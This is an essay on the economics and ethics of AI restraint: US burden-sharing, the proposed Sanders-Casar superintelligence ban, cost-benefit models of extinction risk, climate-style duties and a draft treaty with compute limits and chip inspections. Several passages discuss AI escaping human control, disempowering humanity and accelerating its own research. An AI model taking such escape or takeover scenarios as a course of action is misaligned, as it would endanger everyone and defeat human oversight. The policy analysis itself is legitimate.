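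If Egel and colleagues are right, the United States is like the leader that pays 100 and gets at least 120. But Washington tends to sign treaties with countries that already matter to its economy, so some of the extra trade may be a cause of the alliances rather than a result. Halving the commitments also wouldn't necessarily undo the trade that grew under them, since companies keep their suppliers and customers. The estimate is probably better evidence that commitments and trade are correlated than of how much trade would be lost. Neither Drezner nor Egel and colleagues tried to value the chance of avoiding a war between great powers, which could easily outweigh everything they counted.

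### Washington asks others to contribute

The Trump administration has adopted the economists' vocabulary to argue that the United States pays too much. In *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*, Miran (2025), speaking as chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, named two global public goods that the United States provides. One is its "security umbrella", and the other is the dollars and government bonds in which much of the world trades and saves.

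American taxpayers fund the security umbrella, and American soldiers take the risks. The burden of the dollar is less obvious. Foreign demand for dollars keeps the currency strong, which makes American goods expensive abroad and foreign goods cheap at home. Miran blamed this for persistent trade deficits and for part of the decline in manufacturing jobs, which have fallen by more than a third from their peak. He acknowledged that the same demand lets the United States borrow cheaply.

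He suggested five ways for other countries to share the burden. They could accept American tariffs without retaliating, open their markets and buy more American goods, spend more on defence and on American weapons, build factories in the United States, or "simply write checks to Treasury". He also argued that the issue went beyond fairness, because a country that loses its industry will eventually be unable to supply either good. Opponents of AI restraint could make the same argument about a country that gives up its lead in AI.

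Miran's account of the dollar surprised some economists. Timothy Taylor, on the blog Conversable Economist (2025), contrasted it with the threat of a 100 per cent tariff on any country that abandoned the dollar. That threat is hard to reconcile with the claim that the dollar's international role is a burden on the United States. Sundaram (2025), in *Trump Wants World to Subsidise US Empire*, denied that the arrangement benefits everyone and read the speech as a demand that other countries help pay for American dominance.

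A leader always has a motive to understate how much it gains. The leader that values a measure at 120 could claim to value it at 80 and ask each of the ten others for 3. If they believed the claim, they would pay, and the leader's bill would fall from 100 to 70. If they didn't, the leader would have to pay in full or carry out a threat that would hurt itself. Miran weakened his bargaining position by promising that the United States would remain the provider of the world's reserve currency.

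The White House's December 2025 National Security Strategy went further, declaring an end to the days of the United States "propping up the entire world order like Atlas". The White House expected wealthy allies to take the main responsibility for their own regions. Those that did might receive better terms on trade, shared technology and arms purchases. The strategy also stated that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should drive the world forward.

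Anyone who argues that the United States should pay for AI safety because it already pays for peace has to persuade a government that thinks it has paid too much for peace already. Yet that government has kept the power that came with paying for it. It asked Congress for about $1 trillion in defence spending for 2026 while telling its allies to look after themselves.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

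The United States resembles the leader in the example in some ways. Its economy produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it can bear a cost that would ruin a small country, and it has a great deal to lose in a worldwide disaster. It is also unusually well placed to act, because most of the leading developers are American and would be bound by a national limit on frontier training. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued was in the United States, compared with 15 per cent in China. Whether the country's own share of the benefit would exceed its cost depends on estimates of the danger, which vary widely.

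The comparison is much weaker on power. An aircraft carrier that protects Japan still belongs to the United States, which can send it elsewhere. Military spending can strain an economy, but it strengthens the country that pays for it. A government that forbids its companies to train a more capable model gives up whatever strength that model would have brought.

AI safety spending is a closer match for defence spending. The United States could pay for research on controlling AI systems, government testing laboratories, and protection of models against theft. Other countries would benefit from published safety research without paying for it, and American companies could use it too. None of this spending has to shorten the American lead. The best historical parallel for giving up an advantage is Britain's campaign against the slave trade. Britain, a leading power, abandoned a profitable business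 and then used its navy to stop others from continuing it.

Military protection also differs from AI safety in that a country can withhold it from particular countries. At a rally in February 2024, Trump said he had told the leader of a NATO country that he would not defend it against Russia if it did not pay. The United States could carry out that threat. But if American restraint prevents an AI system from escaping human control, it protects every country, including those that refused to help and those that raced ahead.

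Washington would have to punish free riders in another way, for instance by denying them chips. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), that would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. The export restriction would give other governments a reason to follow, although it would have less effect on a country that made its own chips.

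Paying for AI safety also differs from American spending on peace in how many countries have to act. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) separates public goods that one country can supply from those that need every country. If an asteroid were approaching the Earth, the United States could fund a mission alone, and one success would save everybody. Other goods depend on states agreeing not to do something, so a single state can spoil the result. An arsenal large enough to deter an attack is more like the asteroid mission, while restraint in AI is closer to the goods that one state can spoil.

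In the example, the measure costs the leader 100 and is worth 120 to it. Now suppose there is a probability p that a rival builds the dangerous system anyway, in which case the measure achieves nothing. The leader's expected benefit is then 120 × (1 − p), which covers the cost only if p is below about 17 per cent. The expected benefit to the whole world is 320 × (1 − p), which covers the cost as long as p is below about 69 per cent. If p is between these two figures, the leader can expect to lose by adopting the measure even though the world as a whole can expect to gain.

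If the leader would also lose power worth a further 50 whenever the rival went ahead, it should restrain itself only when p is below about 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about acting alone. One may expect China to go ahead, and the other may expect Chinese progress to slow once there are no better American models to copy.

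Advocates of stopping the most dangerous AI work have accepted large sacrifices without relying on the comparison with American spending on peace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China and includes a draft treaty. It acknowledges risks to the American lead, possible leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and costs to industry and financial markets. It argues for accepting these because a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be more dangerous. Under such an agreement, the United States would not bear the burden alone.

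### A proposal to bind one country

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further in September 2026 with the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligent systems. A system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors liken to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

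The bill would also pause work on other advanced systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

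Both conditions for ending the pause concern events in Washington, so the restraint is unilateral. China could speed up the day after the bill became law, and American companies would still have to stop. The sponsors want other countries to join, and the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, but American companies' duties would not depend on whether those efforts worked.

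Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason for government rather than companies to make the rules, but it does not address the fear that a foreign rival will overtake those companies.

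The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long wanted a federal AI agency, raised that fear on the day the sponsors announced the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, called a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps even one lasting several years, but preferred a rule letting developers build more powerful systems once they had convinced an independent authority that they could control them. Unlike a permanent ban, this rule would give companies an incentive to solve the safety problem. But the United States would still be waiting alone, and if nobody could meet the standard, it might wait as long as it would under a permanent ban.

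The ban could affect existing models as well as future ones. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to a clause that forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors said in September that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. On this reading, the bill would take away the tool that American companies are using to extend their lead.

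Sanders's justification resembles the case for buying insurance. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that in a Senate speech in early December he conceded that the experts' fears might turn out to be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". He wants to protect Americans as well as everyone else, so he need not ask them to make a sacrifice purely for others. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters. The engineer, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. But as insurance for Americans, a ban in one country would work only if it also made a disaster abroad less likely.

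Other politicians and campaigners put more emphasis on an agreement with China. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for one with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. He had earlier urged Trump and Xi Jinping to strike a deal that each side could verify.

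The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders will reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. Casar has meanwhile called for a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. It would not restrict most of the industry, but if a lead grows because AI does AI research, the United States could lose much of its advantage under even that narrow ban unless China accepted one too.

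## How much a nation should pay, and what it owes to foreigners

A leading nation that pays 100 for something worth 120 to it has made a good bargain, but those figures are invented. A standard way for governments to find real ones is to put a price on small changes in people's risk of death.

### The price of a small reduction in risk

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Many people who worry about such disasters are longtermists, who give great weight to the vast number of people who might live in the future. That view can demand enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept such sacrifices. Their own argument assumes only that people want to avoid being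 killed in the next ten years.

The method starts from what people will pay for safety. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million, which would prevent one death on average. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life, and American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a value of $14.2 million, in 2025 prices.

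There are about 340 million Americans. A policy that lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves 340,000 American lives on average, worth about $4.8 trillion. That is roughly 15 per cent of what the United States produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in it is at least five in nine. They use the lowest value of life in the department's range at the time, $7 million, and assume that the government pays at once but gets the whole benefit ten years later, discounted at 7 per cent a year. Even so, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. They list measures that they expect to achieve this for less than $400 billion over a decade, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines,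 monitoring of waste water for new germs, and research on AI safety. Americans who are already alive would get about 80 per cent of the benefit, which is enough on its own to cover the cost.

All these figures count only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Worldwide, the same 0.1-point reduction in risk would save about 8 million lives. A purely national calculation can still favour paying, but counting foreigners matters more when the price is higher. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could gain by sharing the cost.

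### How much risk is growth worth?

Spending on vaccines and laboratories leaves AI development alone. The economist Charles Jones asked the harder question of when a society should stop developing AI and give up the growth it would bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction for every year that people use it. They should go on for as long as

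value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10 ÷ 1, or 10. For an average American today, the left-hand side is about 6, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, another dollar means less to them and staying alive is worth more dollars, so the left-hand side rises until it reaches 10 and they should stop. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the right-hand side is only 5, so they should never start.

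How soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, however rich they are. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

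Jones also works out the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking to get the technology.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, which Jones finds more plausible, even unlimited wealth is not worth much risk. But if AI halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, a risk of more than one in four would be acceptable, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra wealth does. Two people who agree about the danger of AI may therefore disagree about restraint because one expects AI to cure ageing and the other expects it to bring wealth.

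### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025), takes the development of AI for granted and examines what share of national income should go on making it safer. It begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people exposed to it. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

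In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of it a disaster either happens or does not. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With the cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for risk and 180 years for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

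For his main estimate, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 per cent, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, the best level falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9 per cent. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the main estimate to 29.5 per cent.

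Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and suggested that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research.

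The main estimate is hard to reconcile with the value of life it assumes. At Jones's figure of about $85,000 for GDP per head, spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. The risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to treat ten years of income as one unit while measuring the value of life in single years, which overstates the benefit of safety spending relative to its cost by a factor of ten. If both were in the same units, the inputs for the main estimate would justify no spending.

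By the simpler calculation, removing a 1 per cent risk entirely would still be worth about 12 per cent of GDP a year for a decade. But how much a nation should spend depends heavily on how much each dollar lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion, a little over 1 per cent of a year's GDP, to lower it by 0.1 percentage points. Jones's main estimate implies that even the first dollars spent would be less than a twentieth as effective. Part of the gap may arise because Shulman and Thornley include pandemics and nuclear war, against which there are well-tried measures.

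### What the calculations leave out

Neither paper measures the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that, across a thousand versions of the present world, their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. With the current value of life and their other cautious assumptions, the measures would pay for themselves if they prevented a catastrophe in just 3 worlds out of 10,000. That threshold is low, but it applies to the whole list of measures. AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest goes on pandemics. Their total is therefore little help in deciding how much to spend on AI, and even less in deciding whether to slow it down.

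Delay also leads to deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence could stop ageing and raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. On that assumption, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. Waiting is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk quickly enough, but in most of his cases the best wait is less than ten years. He favours moving fast until the technology is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before its full release.

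Bostrom counts only people alive today. Anyone who thinks extinction would be worse than the deaths of those people, because it would also prevent future generations, should accept much less risk. Haggstrom, who admires some of Bostrom's other work, finds the case for hurrying "abhorrent".

Bostrom's figures can still be used to test a short delay. Suppose a 90-day wait, the longest that Amodei wants the law to require, postponed a superintelligence that would have immediately ended all deaths. About 15 million people would die during the wait, which would have to lower the risk of extinction by nearly 0.2 percentage points to save as many. If the superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of 0.02 points would be enough. Americans would also lose income. If AI raised annual growth from 2 to 10 per cent, starting three months late would leave American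 output about 2 per cent lower, a loss of more than $600 billion a year. In less than eight years, the total loss would exceed the $4.8 trillion that a 0.1-point reduction in extinction risk is worth to Americans.

A lead over a rival is even harder to put a price on. A government can calculate what a vaccine programme costs, but an eight-month lead over China has no market price. If giving up those months raised the chance of an equally deadly war by 0.1 percentage points, that would cancel the whole benefit of the safer technology.

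*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes one state's lead in its calculation. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The choice depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Three of the outcomes match the columns of the earlier payoff table, but the model adds one in which the leader pauses while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races. Opponents of early regulation fear this outcome, but the leader has not made a mistake, because it fears catastrophe more than losing and accepts the chance of being overtaken.

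### Who ought to pay

Any sacrifice beyond self-interest has to rest on duty. Climate ethics has the most developed argument of that kind, since philosophers have spent decades asking which countries should bear the cost of a global danger. Mittiga (2019), in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, identifies three main principles:

- Polluter pays: those who caused the problem should pay in proportion to their contribution.
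- Ability to pay: the wealthy should pay in proportion to their wealth.
- Beneficiary pays: those who gained from the harmful activity should pay in proportion to their gain.

The polluter principle is the most demanding for a country that hosts the leading AI companies. If computing power is a fair measure of who creates the risk, Epoch AI's count of supercomputers implies that the United States would owe about three quarters of the cost of a global safety programme, or $300 billion if the programme cost $400 billion.

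Two objections to making polluters pay are weaker for AI than for the climate. The people who burned coal in the nineteenth century are dead, and they did not know what it would do to the atmosphere. The companies building frontier AI still exist, and they can hardly claim they don't know about the danger, because in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

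It is less clear who the polluter is. An American company may create the risk, but customers in Germany and India buy its product and so encourage the company to build the next one. Mittiga wants to charge emissions to the country that consumes the goods instead of the one that makes them, and the same rule for AI would shift part of the bill abroad. The harm is also uncertain, because the catastrophe has not happened and may never. In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) responds to a similar complaint about climate damage. He argues that uncertainty makes the principle hard to apply but not wrong, and that anyone trying to prevent a harm has to work out what causes it.

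Ability to pay avoids the question of blame. With about a quarter of the world's output, the United States would owe about $100 billion of the $400 billion. Norway and Japan would also owe, although neither has a leading AI company. Caney uses this principle to fill the gaps left by the first, for example where the polluters are dead. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney's combination asks very little of the poor, even for costs they created. That weakness would matter more for AI, because China's income per head is far below America's, and a rule that excused poorer countries might excuse the only close rival.

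Under the third principle, the United States would again owe a large share, because it gets most of the industry's profits and tax revenue along with any military advantage. But a doctor in Kenya who diagnoses patients with an American model also benefits, and nobody has a good estimate of how the gains divide between makers and users. The principle also requires payment regardless of blame, so a country that had opposed the technology from the start would still have to contribute if it later benefited from it.

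All three principles put the United States among the largest payers, but none of them implies that it should give up its lead without compensation. Caney distinguishes a duty to cut back on the harmful activity from a duty to pay for protection against its effects. Only a country with frontier developers can restrain them, whereas any country can contribute money. If ability to pay is the right principle, other rich countries might owe the United States compensation for restraining its developers. The Trump administration already wants other countries to pay for American military protection, and it could make a better case for this compensation.

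### When others do not do their share

Suppose a safety programme costs 100 and ten equally rich countries owe 10 each, but five refuse to pay. The other five must either pay 10 each and leave the programme half funded, or pay 20 each.

The philosopher Liam Murphy defends stopping at 10 in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He regards helping others as a joint undertaking in which each person has a fair share, and thinks it unfair that someone who has done their share should have to do other people's too. Miller (2008), in lectures on climate change, looked for principles that would tell each person or group what to do so that together they kept emissions at a safe level. If some do nothing, the total effort falls short. Miller argued in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011) that the others may have good reasons to do more but that justice does not require it.

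Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) supports the opposite view. Someone who walks past a drowning child is not excused because other people were nearby. If two children are drowning and one of two bystanders walks off, few people would say that the other may save just one child and leave. Murphy recognised that such cases count against his view. Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), argues that the victims' claims are no weaker because somebody else has ignored them. The bystander who rescues both children has a complaint only against the one who left.

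Karnein's answer is more convincing where lives are at stake and the extra cost is bearable. If the five countries can pay 20 each without hardship, the unfairness between them and the other five is a poor reason to let people die. The unfairness would be a better reason if each had to pay 50.

For AI, however, the dispute matters mostly for financial contributions. When one country fails to cut its carbon emissions, another can make up for it by cutting more, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. The United States could likewise pay China's share of a research budget, but extra caution at American laboratories could not make up for a reckless Chinese one. Whether American restraint would still make a catastrophe less likely is a factual question, separate from whether the United States has a duty to take up the slack.

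### The government as trustee

A government spends other people's money and takes risks with other people's lives. In *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985), the American diplomat George Kennan compared government to an agent whose main obligation is to the society it represents. A lawyer may give their own savings to charity but not their client's, and on this view a president has no right to give away the country's lead in AI to benefit foreigners.

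The objection is strong against pure generosity. It does not apply to spending that is justified by the American lives it saves, and citizens could still choose to be generous. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for things that mainly help future generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, up to the amount that people alive today are willing to give. Voters could approve help for foreigners in the same way.

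The comparison with an agent also has a limit. A trustee who manages a factory for a family may put the family's profits ahead of a stranger's, but may not poison the stranger's well to increase them. If American companies are putting foreigners at risk, stopping the companies is closer to not poisoning the well than to giving money away. The trustee objection is therefore much weaker against a duty not to endanger people than against a duty to rescue them from dangers that others created.

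### A precedent in the price of carbon

American regulators have already had to decide how much weight to give harm to foreigners. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. When the Obama administration adopted a common figure in 2010, it counted harm worldwide, though its experts estimated that only 7 to 23 per cent of that harm would fall on the United States.

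The first Trump administration switched to counting only domestic damage. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office compared the two approaches and found that, at the same discount rate, the estimate for a tonne emitted that year was about $50 globally and about $7 domestically. The Biden administration went back to counting global damage, at first using a figure of $51. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised it to $190 after updating the science and giving more weight to the future. As Shulman and Thornley point out, counting damage to foreigners can change whether rules for power plants and vehicles are worth their cost. For example, a measure that costs $30 for each tonne it prevents would be worthwhile at the $50 estimate but not at $7.

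Officials defended the global figure on grounds of reciprocity as well as kindness to foreigners. If the United States ignores the damage it does abroad, they argued, other countries will ignore the damage they do to Americans, and everyone will emit too much. If each tonne the United States cuts leads other countries to cut r tonnes, Americans gain $7 × (1 + r), which reaches $50 when r is a little above 6. Trevor Houser and Kate Larsen found in *Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the U.S.* (2021) that other countries had pledged to cut between 6.1 and 6.8 tonnes for every tonne the United States had pledged to cut.

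On those numbers, self-interest alone justifies the global figure. But a pledge made alongside an American one is not always a response to it. China wants cleaner air and a large share of the solar panel market whatever the United States does, and some countries will miss their targets. If only a third of the pledged cuts were a response to American policy, r would be about 2 and the figure that served American interests would be about $21. Similarly, an AI safety rule that costs Americans more than its direct protection is worth to them could still serve their interests if it led other countries to adopt similar rules.

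Current policy gives foreigners less weight than either of these figures would. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that calculated the social cost of carbon, and in May the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a price on greenhouse gas emissions except where a law plainly requires it. Trump also brought back 2003 instructions for regulators to focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States and report effects abroad separately. Under those instructions, regulators would credit an AI safety rule that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points with saving 340,000 Americans, and would report the other 8 million or so people separately.

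## The case for restraint only if others join

Under conditional restraint, a country holds back only if others join, rather than acting first in the hope that they will follow, as the argument from reciprocity recommends. This position appeals to people, including several heads of leading AI companies, who take the danger seriously but think that one country or company would achieve little by stopping alone.

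### What the companies have offered

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he too would prefer a slower pace, but he doubted anyone could enforce an agreement with China. If the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he argued, companies like his and Hassabis's could settle the pace between themselves, and he was confident they would be able to.

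On 4 June Anthropic made a more formal offer in *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark present evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its systems. The length of task that the best models can complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and they expect that Anthropic would do so if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. They write that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front.

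This is weaker than a pledge. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a credible pause would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but they propose none. David Sacks summarized Anthropic's position as "you want the government to save us from... you", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*. Gary Marcus thought that Anthropic had no real wish to pause and was preparing for its sale of shares.

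Willison (2026) quotes a suggestion from the programmer Jeremy Howard that needs no treaty. The company with the best model would let everyone else use it but stop using it for its own frontier research. Howard reasons that the frontier could not then advance. That does not quite follow, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. Howard does not want AI to slow down, but he was pointing out that a company that does could start by limiting its own research.

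On 28 July employees of the main American developers published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

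An early version of the statement had 1,171 signatories, and Willison later reported 1,324. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei with several of his co-founders. Some of these people could slow their own companies, but the statement does not commit them to doing so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many signatories and found that they wanted the ability to pause later rather than a pause now.

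OpenAI supported the statement as a company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes its view that AI may one day advance so fast that the world will need to pace it. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which may be one reason it is so mild.

### Pledges that wait for a match

The simplest form of conditional restraint is a pledge that takes effect when a rival makes the same one. For example, Congress could pass a law that would limit frontier training once China adopted an equivalent limit. The law would have no economic cost until then. Afterwards, new products would arrive later and growth would slow in both countries. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a matching pledge rules out the worst result, in which one country holds back while the other races, as long as each can tell whether the other is complying.

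Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half speed, and one secretly continues at full speed. For every month that this goes unnoticed, the cheater gains half a month's worth of normal progress, so if its rival takes a year to find out, it has gained six months. Under a pledge without verification, each country would have to rely on spies, leaks from employees and the quality of the other's released models to detect cheating, which would be hard if the cheater kept its best models secret.

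The condition may also never be met. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. It is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Yet every nuclear power except North Korea, which began testing later, had stopped by the end of the 1990s. A conditional agreement can therefore influence governments before it binds them, though these governments also had other reasons to stop.

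### A treaty with inspections

A treaty can add inspections to the pledge. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it, and it would set three levels of control according to the number of computing operations used to train a model:

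- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, there are no restrictions on scale.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold that triggers the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

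Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and have inspectors count them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform roughly 8 × 10^15 operations a second and would need about four years to reach the upper limit of about 10^24 operations.

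This protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^22, and the 16 chips could train it in less than two months. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

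Most of the immediate cost would fall on AI companies and their investors, many of them American. Everyone else would give up the benefits of better AI, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A fixed ceiling stops the leader but lets the follower continue until it reaches the same level. They accept this because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable.

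A country that cheated successfully could end up alone with the most powerful technology in the world. Cheating in secret would require hiding thousands of chips, the electricity to run them and a skilled staff. Cheating openly would be easier, since a government could expel the inspectors and start training on chips it already had. If the treaty required countries to destroy their chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI, which means countries give up less under the treaty but have less time to respond to a violation. The response would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project.

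Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent for verification. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. Favaro and Clark add that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the chips used for training have many innocent uses. Detecting a violation of the treaty was also not enough to stop it. The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014, failed to bring it back into compliance, and withdrew in 2019.

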